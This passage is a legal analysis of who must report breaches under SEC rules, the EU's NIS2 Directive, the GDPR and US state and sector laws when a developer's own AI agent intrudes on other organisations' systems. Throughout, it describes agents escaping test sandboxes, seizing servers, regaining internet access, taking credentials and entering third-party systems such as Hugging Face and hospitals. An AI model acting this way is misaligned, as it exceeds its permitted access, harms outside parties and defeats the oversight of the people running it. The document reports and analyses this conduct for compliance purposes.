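The SEC took its test of materiality from Supreme Court cases on securities fraud. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision, or if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company has to weigh how likely an uncertain event is against how large it would be. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court held that reports of harm from a company's product can be material even if they aren't statistically significant. The SEC adds that companies should resolve doubts in favour of investors. Husch Blackwell explains that the SEC declined to set a threshold in dollars or as a share of revenue because an incident can be material without crossing one.

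Suppose an intruder gets into two listed companies, and each spends $20 million on investigators, repairs and lost business. One has annual revenue of $400 billion, and the other has $200 million. The cost is 0.005% of the larger company's revenue but 10% of the smaller one's, which could easily be its whole profit for the year. On these figures alone, the smaller company should file and the larger one need not.

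But the SEC also lists liabilities to affected parties, the risk of litigation and damage to reputation among the costs of an incident. Suppose the larger company earns $40 billion a year from AI agents, and the breach creates a one-in-ten chance that a regulator will take them off the market for a year. The expected revenue loss is $4 billion, 200 times the direct cost. Most shareholders would want to know about that. Customers might also leave, or demand contract terms that cost the company more than the repairs did.

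The smaller company might hope for the opposite result, because if its insurer pays $18 million of the bill, the remaining cost is 1% of revenue. Counting on this before the insurer agrees would be unwise, because insurers wrote their cyber policies with human attackers in mind, as Foley Hoag notes, and some may exclude or cap losses caused by AI. Insurance also won't bring back customers who no longer trust the company with their data.

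Now suppose the larger company's own model was the intruder and the company's systems were unharmed. The $4 billion is just as important to shareholders, but the company has not experienced a cybersecurity incident, so Item 1.05 does not apply. The developer has to consider both halves of the definition before it considers the amount.

### The clock and the Attorney General's power to delay

A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material. To keep companies from gaining time by putting off that decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident (quoted in the National Law Review), but there is no fixed limit. If a listed developer had decided on Monday 20 July 2026 that an incident was material, its filing would have been due on Friday 24 July. If it had needed until Monday 3 August to work out the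 likely effects, the filing would have been due on Friday 7 August, but the developer would have had to justify the extra two weeks.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company, including on its finances. If the company does not yet know some of this, it amends the filing later. The SEC first proposed requiring more detail about the incident itself, such as when the company discovered it and whether the company had fixed the problem, but the final rule focuses on the effects. A developer could probably comply without naming the model or listing the safeguards its staff had switched off, unless those facts were material.

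The US Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances the Attorney General can add up to another 60, but only for national security risks, as JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* explains. An ongoing investigation by the police or the company does not by itself justify a delay.

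Some companies asked the SEC for more leeway, saying that early disclosure would tip off an intruder who was still in their systems or attract others to the same weakness. The first worry mostly goes away if the intruder is a model that its developer has already shut down. The second remains, because OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in software that JFrog also sells to other companies. If such a flaw were still unpatched and critical services depended on the software, a developer would have a reasonable case for asking the Attorney General for a delay.

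### Other ways investors may have to be told

A company can voluntarily use Item 8.01 of Form 8-K to report any other event it thinks shareholders would find important. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to use it for incidents they had not found to be material, so that investors could assume an Item 1.05 filing meant a serious incident. Companies can also use Item 8.01 to report an attack on someone else's systems, since it doesn't depend on the definition in Item 106.

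Quarterly and annual reports are compulsory, and several parts of them could require a developer to discuss such an attack. If the victim sues, the developer may have to describe the case under legal proceedings and record a probable loss in its accounts. If customers leave and the effect on results is material, management has to discuss it. The company must also describe the main risks of investing in its shares. The annual cybersecurity disclosure under Item 106 is less likely to cover the attack, because the SEC defined a "cybersecurity threat" as a threat to the company's own systems. A developer could use that disclosure to explain how it keeps intruders out, and discuss the danger its models pose to other people's systems only in the general risk section.

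These reports can come months after the event, and the wait may get longer. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026) describes a May proposal that would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. A large company whose financial year ends in December currently has to report on the July to September quarter by about 9 November. If it chose half-yearly reports, it might not mention a July breach until its annual report, due around 1 March.

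A company that is going public has to describe its risks in a registration statement. Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, four models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had discovered to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

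This does not mean that Anthropic thought each intrusion was material. Companies tend to disclose more in a registration statement than the law requires, because investors who bought the shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. In them, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any AI company could hurt its business "even if our own models do not cause such harm". If it had left out the four models, a reader could have taken that phrase to mean that its own models had never caused such harm.

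Anti-fraud law is meant to prevent that sort of half-truth. US law doesn't require a company to publish every material fact as soon as it learns of it, but what the company does tell investors must not mislead them. In 2018, for example, Alphabet found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a claim that this was misleading. A listed developer that warns its agents "could" someday enter other companies' systems, when it knows that they already have, would risk the same claim.

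The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also applies when a private company sells shares. OpenAI doesn't have to file 8-Ks, but it can't mislead the investors it raises money from. If one of them asks whether its models have broken into anyone else's systems, a false answer could be securities fraud.

### Whether Item 1.05 will survive

On 10 April 2026, five trade associations for banks and securities firms asked the SEC to rescind both Item 1.05 and Item 106, or else to narrow them considerably and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity (summarised in Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the associations ask for the same relief for foreign companies. A petition before the SEC also asks it to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirements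 of Form 6-K (SEC, *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*).

Item 1.05 remains in force, and neither of the SEC's proposals to change other disclosure rules is about it. One is its proposal on half-yearly reports. The other, made in November, would overhaul what companies disclose about executive pay, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes.

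Repeal would matter most when the victim is a listed company, because its shareholders would lose a prompt public account of the breach. It would change much less for developers. A listed developer would no longer have to file when its agents seized its own servers, but Item 1.05 has never required it to disclose an attack that harmed only someone else. To require that disclosure, the SEC would have to add a new trigger, such as material liability for an intrusion by the company's own systems.

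## Deciding whether the EU's NIS2 Directive applies

On a close reading, the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) probably doesn't require a developer to report a break-in at somebody else's organisation. It still looks like the general cyber law most likely to do so, because damage to other people can make an incident reportable. Under the CIRCIA and SEC rules, reporting depends on what the incident does to the company that has to report it.

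As a directive, NIS2 binds the EU's member states, which had until October 2024 to write it into national law. A company therefore complies with, say, French or Irish law rather than with NIS2 itself. National laws can be stricter, since NIS2 sets only a minimum.

### Sectors, sizes and digital services

NIS2 applies to organisations that operate in the EU, belong to a type listed in one of its two annexes, and are at least medium-sized. Medium-sized generally means having at least 50 staff, or having both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. A few types, such as telecoms providers, are covered at any size. The first annex lists eleven sectors of "high criticality", including energy, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and the second lists seven more sectors.

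Developing AI models is not on either list. A developer comes under NIS2 because of something else it does, and there are five likely routes:

- **Cloud computing.** The definition includes software that customers use on demand over a network. A company that sells access to its models this way, with each customer ordering as much as it needs, probably fits. A free chatbot is harder to place, because its users don't administer any computing resources.
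- **Data centres.** A company's in-house data centre doesn't count, so a cluster that a developer uses only to train its own models is outside the definition until the developer rents some of it out.
- **Managed services.** These consist of installing, running or maintaining a customer's systems. A developer that sells an agent to look after clients' servers could qualify.
- **Online platforms.** Search engines, marketplaces and social networks all count.
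- **Research organisations.** Their primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. An AI lab with few products might meet this definition, and so might a testing contractor with 50 staff.

NIS2 plainly covers Google and Meta. It very probably also covers OpenAI and Anthropic, as cloud providers, and Hugging Face, which hosts other people's files and models. A large cloud provider is an "essential" entity, which authorities can inspect at any time. Platforms and research organisations are normally "important" entities, which authorities investigate only when they have some evidence of a violation.

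### Which country receives the report

Most organisations report in the member state where they are established. Cloud, data centre, managed service and platform providers report only in the state of their "main establishment", which is where they mostly make their cybersecurity decisions, regardless of where their servers are. If they make those decisions outside the EU, their main establishment is in the member state where they carry out cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where they have the most employees.

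Suppose a US developer makes its security decisions and runs its security operations in California, and has 400 staff in Dublin and 150 in Paris. It reports to the Irish authorities, even if its agent disrupted a service in Spain. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states it serves and report there. If it doesn't, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it.

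A NIS2 report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some states, to the supervising authority. A report to the AI Office under the AI Act doesn't count as a NIS2 report.

### Damage to other people

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services accessed through networks and information systems. Unlike the US definitions, which use the terms "experienced by" and "registrant's", it does not specify whose data or services must be compromised.

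An incident is "significant", and so reportable, if it meets either of two tests:

- It has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the entity's services or financial loss for the entity.
- It has affected, or could affect, other people or organisations by causing them "considerable material or non-material damage".

Possible harm is enough for both tests, whereas CISA's proposed rule requires actual harm. But under NIS2, something must have been compromised. If an agent attacks a firewall and fails to get through, that is a "near miss", which companies may report voluntarily.

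Suppose a developer that sells cloud services tests an AI agent on a separate research cluster, and the agent breaks into a hospital's systems and copies patient files. The event compromises the confidentiality of data and causes damage to the hospital and its patients, who are "other" persons. Read on their own, the two definitions seem to cover the developer.

However, Article 23(1), which creates the duty, applies to incidents with a significant impact on "the provision of their services", meaning the reporting entity's own services. The agent didn't affect the developer's cloud service. A narrow reading is also supported by the directive's preamble, under which companies should consider how important the affected systems are to their own services and how many of their users the incident affects. On this reading, damage to others matters when it results from a problem with the service.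 For example, a clinic would count as the other person if a cloud provider's storage failed and the clinic couldn't see its patients' records for a day.

There has to be some link between the incident and the company reporting it, and the only one in the text is the company's services. Lawmakers could sensibly have added a link based on who caused the incident, but they did not. A regulator could argue that Article 23(1) relies on the two tests to explain what a significant impact is, so any incident that meets the damage test has one. But that reading would also require a power company to report the hospital break-in after reading about it in a newspaper.

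The damage test therefore widens the kinds of harm that count, but it probably doesn't make a developer responsible for reporting an incident at an unrelated organisation. This changes if the agent goes through the developer's own service. For example, if the agent steals customers' keys from the developer's cloud and uses them to enter the customers' systems, it has compromised the service, and the damage to those customers counts.

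### The numerical thresholds

For cloud, data centre, managed service and platform providers, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) spells out when an incident is significant. A cloud provider has to report if an incident meets any one of these criteria:

| Type of harm | Threshold for a cloud provider | Must someone suspect malice? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct financial loss to the provider | More than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower | No |
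| Theft of the provider's trade secrets | Any | No |
| Death, or considerable damage to health | One person | No |
| Unauthorised access to systems | Capable of severely disrupting operations | Yes |
| Complete outage | More than 30 minutes | No |
| Limited availability | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million of them, whichever is smaller, for over an hour | No |
| Compromise of data related to the service | Any | Yes |
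| Compromise of data related to the service | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million of them, whichever is smaller | No |

For the first three, an incident counts if it could cause the harm. Managed service providers have the same thresholds as cloud providers. Data centres have to report any complete outage, however short. Search engines, marketplaces and social networks have no minimum duration.

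The European Commission describes the criteria as exhaustive, though national laws may go further. The criteria greatly narrow the general damage test. If the injured party is neither the provider nor one of its users, only death or considerable damage to health counts, not lost revenue or stolen files. Even for deaths and injuries, the preamble gives the example of an incident "affecting a relevant entity", which suggests that the provider's own systems have to be involved. A developer that qualifies only as a research organisation is outside this regulation and has to apply the general tests instead.

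The financial threshold is low for a large company because it is the lower of €500,000 and 5% of annual turnover. For any developer with turnover above €10 million, it is therefore €500,000. Suppose an incident costs a provider €220,000 for outside investigators, €150,000 for lawyers, €40,000 in overtime and €130,000 in compensation to customers. The total of €540,000 makes the incident significant. The regulation excludes regulators' fines and the cost of improving monitoring afterwards from this total.

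Two or more smaller incidents also count as one significant incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. OpenAI's agents seized an internal server in June and regained internet access in July, soon after staff had rebuilt the server. If each episode had cost €300,000 and both came from the same weakness in the sandbox, the combined €600,000 would have exceeded the threshold.

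It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to report the seizure of its own server than whether it had to report the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI found that no customer data was involved, and it could argue that an internal research server plays no part in providing its services. However, the Commission counts a loss of trade secrets as significant even if customers notice no change in the service. Agents with administrator rights and internet access could presumably have copied some of OpenAI's trade secrets. A cautious company would have filed an early warning, particularly since, under the directive, notifying does not in itself increase liability.

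### Intrusions that nobody intended

Two of the criteria for cloud providers apply only to "suspectedly malicious" events, a phrase the regulation doesn't define. A victim can apply it easily enough, because the criteria require only suspicion. Anyone in Hugging Face's position would have suspected malice until they learned who was behind the intrusion, and OpenAI's later explanation could not have made that suspicion unreasonable.

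The phrase fits much less well when a developer already knows that the intruder is its own model. Malice ordinarily means wanting to do harm, and OpenAI's staff did not want to. The preamble's example is an attacker who hides in a network "with a view to causing disruption" later. NIS2 also requires companies to report whether they suspect "unlawful or malicious acts", which implies that an act can be unlawful without being malicious.

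However, security staff routinely call code malicious because of what it does, whatever its author intended. An agent that steals passwords and evades controls behaves as an attacker would and could do the same damage. Reading "malicious" this way serves the law's purpose better, but the narrower reading is closer to the text, and a company facing a fine would surely rely on it.

HSF Kramer is right that an AI attacker changes nothing for the victim under NIS2. But when the target is the developer's own cloud service, whether the developer must report a data compromise can depend on how a regulator interprets "malicious", because a compromise without malice has to affect far more users before it becomes reportable.

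### A cloud provider that also trains models

A hypothetical company sells storage and hosted AI models to 2 million users in the EU and earns €3 billion a year. It also trains models, and one of its agents escapes during a test. Five percent of its EU users is 100,000 people, and its financial threshold is €500,000.

| What the agent does | Does the company report under NIS2? |
|---|---|
| Leaves a research cluster and reads patient files at a hospital that isn't a customer | Probably not, because the cloud service is unaffected |
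| Reads the files of 300 cloud customers | Yes if "malicious" covers the agent's behaviour; otherwise only if another criterion applies, such as a loss above €500,000 |
| Overloads the cloud service and takes it offline for 40 minutes | Yes, whatever the cause |
| Takes a hospital's keys from the cloud service and uses them to change medication records | Yes, because it could seriously harm patients |

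The hospital would probably have to report in the first and last cases, because healthcare providers are on the NIS2 list and its patients could suffer considerable damage. In the first case, only the hospital would have a duty to report.

### Deadlines and contents

Both early deadlines start when the company becomes "aware" of a significant incident. For the digital providers, the Commission explains that this happens when, after an initial assessment, the company has a reasonable degree of certainty that one has occurred. A tip from outside obliges the company to make that assessment promptly, but doesn't start the deadlines by itself.

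Suppose the cloud provider's staff see an alert at 09:00 on Monday 7 September and are reasonably certain by 15:00 that the incident is significant.

1. **By 15:00 on Tuesday 8 September**, they send an early warning. It states whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
2. **By 15:00 on Thursday 10 September**, they send an incident notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces that would help others recognise the intruder.
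3. **Within a month of that notification**, so by 10 October if they sent it on the last day, they send a final report with a detailed description, the likely root cause, the measures taken and any effects across borders.

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The authorities can ask for updates between reports. They should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give practical advice if the company asks for it.

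If NIS2 applied to Hugging Face and the company became aware of the breach on 13 July, it had to submit an early warning by 14 July, a notification by 16 July and a final report by about 16 August. It could have named OpenAI's agents as the cause in the final report, since OpenAI had come forward on 20 July. But OpenAI did not publish its technical report until 26 August, and NIS2 did not require OpenAI to give Hugging Face the details sooner.

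### Telling customers

NIS2 also requires companies to notify the "recipients of their services" "where appropriate", but only of significant incidents likely to affect the provision of the service. A cloud provider whose agent read some customers' files without interrupting the service could argue that this duty doesn't apply.

A second duty concerns significant cyber threats, which are those that could severely affect a company's systems or its users. The company must tell potentially affected customers how they can protect themselves and, where appropriate, describe the threat. If an agent has copied customers' passwords, this should mean telling them to change those passwords. Under the preamble, the information should be free and easy to understand, but the company only has to make its best efforts to inform customers.

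Neither NIS2 duty requires the developer to warn organisations that don't receive its services, such as a hospital that has never bought anything from it. A supervising authority can order an essential entity to warn those "with regard to which they provide services or carry out activities". The authority might argue that breaking into a hospital during a test is an activity with regard to that hospital, but this would strain the wording.

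Even if NIS2 doesn't apply to the developer, Article 30 lets it voluntarily report a significant incident, a threat or a near miss to a CSIRT, and doing so cannot create new obligations for it. The CSIRT can then warn the organisations at risk. But authorities may deal with compulsory reports first, so a developer that knows which hospital its agent entered would do better to contact the hospital as well.

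### The UK's bill

The UK still uses its 2018 regulations, which implemented the EU's earlier cybersecurity directive. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, managed service providers and designated critical suppliers, among others, according to Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*. Comms Council UK (2026) says the bill's definition of an incident includes events capable of affecting systems, even if they compromise no data. Technology providers could also have to tell customers about significant incidents.

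The bill is in its last stages. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The new duties will take longer because ministers must set much of the detail in secondary legislation. Compliance Hub (2026) expects them to take effect around 2028. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee wants ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation.

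Unlike the drafters of NIS2, the UK government knew about developer-caused breaches while it could still change the bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) warned of serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions" and announced a specialist team to respond to major ones. A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

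In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is right, the UK could investigate a developer whose model had harmed a third party without first classifying the developer as a cloud provider. But the power to inspect is only useful once the government knows about an incident, and whether developers will have to report incidents depends on the secondary legislation.

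## Checking personal-data and sector breach laws

Personal-data laws apply to far more organisations than the cyber laws, since almost every organisation keeps records about people. They mostly require whoever was responsible for the data at the time of the breach to report it. If a developer's model copies patient files from a hospital, the hospital has to report. The developer's position is less clear, because the copied files usually end up in its logs.

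### Controllers and processors in the EU

The GDPR distinguishes a controller from a *processor*, which handles personal data on a controller's behalf. A hospital is the controller of its patients' records, and the cloud company that stores them is a processor. Under *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, a controller that takes longer than 72 hours to report a breach has to give the data protection authority its reasons. The processor has to tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay" but does not have to tell the authority. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the controller's 72 hours start when the processor tells it.

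The controller may also have to tell the people whose data it holds. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that Article 34 requires this only if the risk to them is high, a stricter test than the one for reporting to the authority. The controller doesn't have to tell them if the data was properly encrypted or if it has since removed the high risk. It must document every breach, including those it doesn't report.

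If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital that the developer has never dealt with, the developer is neither the controller nor the processor of the hospital's records. It would be a processor if it sold the hospital an assistant for searching those records. If an agent then broke in through that assistant, the developer would have to tell the hospital promptly.

The EU may soon relax these rules. The European Commission has proposed a 96-hour deadline and a duty to notify the authority only when the risk is high, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, also supported 96 hours in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October. White noted the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital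 Omnibus*, that Parliament had yet to settle its position, so the 72-hour deadline still applies. The higher threshold would probably matter more than the extra day. If a hospital's records went to a cooperative developer that locked them away at once, the hospital could argue that the risk was never high and that it did not have to notify the authority.

### Owners and holders in the United States

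Every US state has a breach notification law, and most divide the duty to notify much as California does. In California, a business that owns or licenses personal information must notify the affected residents, and since January 2026 it has had to do so within 30 days of discovering the breach. A business that only maintains the information for someone else must notify the owner or licensee "immediately".

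State laws protect less information than the GDPR does. California's law covers a name combined with sensitive data such as a Social Security number or medical information, or a username with a password that opens an online account, but generally not encrypted data. A breached organization has to follow the law of each state where the affected people live, so a small clinic near a state border may have to meet several deadlines.

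None of these laws depends on an intruder's motives, and they can apply even when there is no intruder. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) describes a hospital system that wrote to patients because a worker had put their data into an unapproved AI tool.

California's law requires notification when an "unauthorized person" has acquired the data. People might argue over whether this covers data taken by an AI model, since a model isn't a person. But the developer is one, because California's Civil Code counts corporations as persons, and the data arrives on the developer's servers.

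States also differ on whether seeing data is enough to count as a breach. California requires that someone acquire the data, whereas New York and Florida also count access. This difference matters for human intruders, who can look at a record without copying it. An AI agent generally copies a record by reading it, because the text passes to the model, normally on the developer's servers, and the developer's software usually saves a transcript.

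### Whether the developer becomes responsible for the copy

Suppose an agent queries a clinic's database and gets back 200 rows about patients. The rows are now in the developer's transcripts, although nobody at the developer asked for them.

The GDPR counts storing data as processing it, so the developer is a controller if it determines the purposes and means of that storage. Even if it never decided to collect anything from the clinic, it did decide to record everything its agents read, and it chose how and for what purpose. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller of the personal data on the pages it indexes, even though its software gathers them without distinguishing personal data from other data. Google's case differs because it meant to gather those pages, while the developer meant its agent to stay in a sandbox. Once the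 developer's staff find the clinic's data and choose whether to study, share or delete it, that difference no longer matters and the developer is very probably a controller. It may have been one from the start.

As a controller, the developer would need a legal basis for keeping the rows and, because they concern health, a further justification under stricter rules. It would have to keep them secure, and it might have to tell the patients that it has their data, unless this would take disproportionate effort. It probably wouldn't have to report the original breach, because the clinic was the controller when its security failed. If the transcripts later leaked, or an employee opened them without permission, the developer would have its own breach to report.

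The GDPR may apply to a developer that runs its tests in the United States if it has an office in the EU. The law covers processing "in the context of the activities" of such an office, and the Court of Justice reads this phrase broadly, so a developer with a large office in Dublin can't safely assume it is exempt. A developer with no EU office could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply. The law covers companies outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and copying a clinic's database by accident is neither.

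Under US state law, the developer plainly doesn't own or license the clinic's records, but it arguably *maintains* them once they are in its logs. In California, a business that maintains other people's data must tell the owner as soon as it discovers that an unauthorised person has acquired it. Here that person would be the developer itself. A court that accepted this reading would make the developer notify the clinic, which almost no other law does. The argument is plausible but not strong, because the drafters surely had hosting companies in mind, and because California defines a breach as one affecting information "maintained by the person or business". When the records were copied, the clinic was the business maintaining them.

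Foley Hoag's doubts about who has to notify are therefore fair for the logged copy, but not for the original breach, which the clinic must report.

### Keeping the data as evidence

Immediately deleting patient records found in its logs could be a mistake for a developer. US courts can penalise a company for losing electronic evidence it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit, and a developer whose agent has broken into a hospital should expect to be sued. HSF Kramer advises victims to preserve evidence of an agent's activity with particular care, since they may be able to recover their losses from an identifiable operator. The logs may also be the only reliable list of whose records the agent took, which the hospital needs to notify the right people.

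Under the GDPR, people can't insist that a company erase data it needs for legal claims, and a similar exception applies to the restrictions on health data. A court can also require a company to keep data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a US magistrate ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. Black Hat MEA's *Why GenAI puts privacy officers on legal ground zero* describes how this order conflicted with the GDPR's principles of collecting little data and erasing it on request. The court lifted the continuing duty later that year, but another court could create the same conflict by ordering a developer to keep its agents' transcripts.

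The exceptions cover only what is necessary, though. To establish what happened, investigators mostly need the agent's commands, the times and a list of the files it opened, and rarely need the diagnoses. The developer could move the transcripts to a store that only a few investigators can open, and give the hospital what it needs to identify its patients. Once the hospital and both sides' lawyers agree, the developer could redact the medical details and keep the rest.

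Until then, it has to be careful about who else sees the transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in one incident, a Claude model reached a database with several hundred rows of "production data". Anthropic was also discussing an outside review that would give METR, an independent evaluator, access to all the transcripts. It didn't say whether the rows were about people. If they were, Anthropic would have needed to redact them or have a legal basis for showing them to METR.

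Developers also use transcripts to train models. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned technology companies in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that they may not train AI on health data or other special categories of personal data unless they comply fully with the GDPR. The statement is about agents that users connect to their own apps, but data that an agent took without permission would probably not be treated more leniently. A developer should therefore remove transcripts containing such data from its training data as soon as it finds them.

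### The sector laws

Healthcare, finance and government contracting have their own breach rules. A developer can have duties under these rules because of its own business or because it supplies a regulated customer. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to report when its agent breaks into an organisation the developer has no dealings with.

| Law | Who reports, and when | Is a developer covered directly? | What if it supplies a covered organisation? |
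|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US health privacy law) | Healthcare providers and health insurers tell patients within 60 days of discovery | Rarely | As a "business associate", it tells the customer within 60 days |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Non-bank financial companies tell the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days if the breach involves at least 500 consumers | Only if it sells services such as lending or tax preparation | Only duties in its contract |
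| US banking regulators' rule | Banks tell their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred | No, unless it is a bank | It tells affected banks as soon as possible about a disruption likely to last four hours or more |
| New York financial services rule | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator tell it within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred | Only with a New York financial licence | Only duties in its contract, but the customer has to report some incidents at its suppliers |
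| DORA (EU financial sector) | Financial firms report within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | No, unless it is a financial firm | It has to help the customer, under terms that DORA requires in the contract |
| US defence contractor rules | Contractors tell the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovery | Yes, if it holds protected defence information under a contract | As a subcontractor, it reports too |

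HIPAA matters most for developers, because many of them sell services to hospitals. An agent that escapes from an unrelated test might happen to break into a hospital that is one of its developer's customers. HIPAA requires a business associate to notify the hospital of "a breach of unsecured protected health information", and doesn't expressly limit this duty to records the hospital had entrusted to the associate. The developer should therefore assume that it has to notify the hospital. If it had never sold the hospital anything, it would have no duty under HIPAA, even if its logs held the same records.

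The bank rule is about disruption, so an agent that quietly copied 50,000 customers' records might not trigger the 36-hour deadline. Under separate guidance that the same regulators issued in 2005, banks should report unauthorised access to sensitive customer information as soon as possible. New York's rule has a wider trigger. If a licensed firm has to report an incident affecting it to any other government body, it also has to tell the New York regulator.

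DORA defines an incident as something "unplanned by the financial entity", which includes an escaped agent. An incident that affects a firm's critical services is major if it involves "malicious" unauthorised access that may lead to data losses. If the access isn't malicious, the incident must also meet two other thresholds, such as the number of clients affected or the length of the outage. The word "malicious" causes the same problem here as it does under NIS2. A bank that has just found an unknown intruder would report the incident, while one that already knew the intruder was a developer's runaway model might have grounds not to.

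The defence rules may soon have a civilian counterpart. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a proposal that would require contractors to report unauthorised access to "controlled unclassified information" within 72 hours of discovering it. This category includes some personal information and details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed only eight hours. The Aerospace Industries Association has asked for 30 days, and the rule was not final in early October. A developer with federal contracts would have to report if its agent accessed such information without authorisation on the developer's own systems, but if the agent took it from another contractor, that contractor would report. An industry source told Starks that agencies don't always mark this information clearly, so the developer might not recognise it.

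### A California hospital and 600 patient records

On Saturday 1 August 2026, an agent that has escaped from a test copies 600 unencrypted patient records from a licensed hospital in California. The records contain names, diagnoses and Social Security numbers, and all the patients live in the state. The developer, which has no contract with the hospital, finds the records in a transcript and tells the hospital on Monday 3 August. The hospital confirms the breach that day.

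| Who sends the notice | Who receives it | Latest date | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hospital | None fixed | No clear duty |
| Hospital | California Department of Public Health | 24 August (15 business days) | California's health facility law |
| Hospital | The 600 patients | 24 August under the health facility law; 2 September under the general breach law; 2 October under HIPAA | All three laws |
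| Hospital | California Attorney General | 15 days after the hospital writes to patients, so 8 September if it writes on 24 August | General breach law, for more than 500 residents |
| Hospital | US Department of Health and Human Services | At the same time as the patients, and by 2 October | HIPAA, for 500 or more people |
| Hospital | Prominent media outlets in California | 2 October | HIPAA, for more than 500 residents of a state |

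One letter to each patient can satisfy all three laws if the hospital sends it by 24 August and includes everything the laws require. HIPAA requires notice "without unreasonable delay" and sets 60 days as the outer limit, so the October date is not a safe target. The hospital's insurer and business partners may also be entitled to notice under their contracts. The financial and contractor rules don't apply, and CISA can't yet require a report.

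If the agent had copied 480 records instead, the hospital would not have to notify the media or the Attorney General, and it could wait until 1 March 2027 to tell the federal health department. The deadlines for telling patients and the state health department would stay the same. A hospital in Germany would have had to notify its data protection authority by 6 August, and tell the patients without undue delay if the risk to them was high.

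The developer's conduct affects the hospital's duty to notify. Under HIPAA, the hospital need not notify anyone if it can demonstrate a low probability that the data was compromised. It has to consider who obtained the records, whether anyone viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. The hospital has a reasonable argument against notification if the developer can prove that nobody opened the transcripts and promises in writing to destroy the records. California's general breach law has no equivalent exception, so the hospital would probably still have to write to the patients.

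California's law also requires a business that notifies people of a breach exposing their Social Security numbers to offer them a year of free identity-theft protection if the business "was the source of the breach". The hospital could say that the developer was the source. On that reading, neither company would have to pay for the protection, because the developer doesn't send the notices. The sensible course is for the hospital to offer the protection and bill the developer for it.

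### When the model takes no personal data

In the best-known cases of 2026, the models took mostly credentials, code and technical files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to the Australian agency that runs the statistics portal. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Statistics about groups of patients are not personal data unless a group is so small that someone could recognise a person in it. So on OpenAI's account, an agent ran commands on a government health server without causing a personal-data breach.

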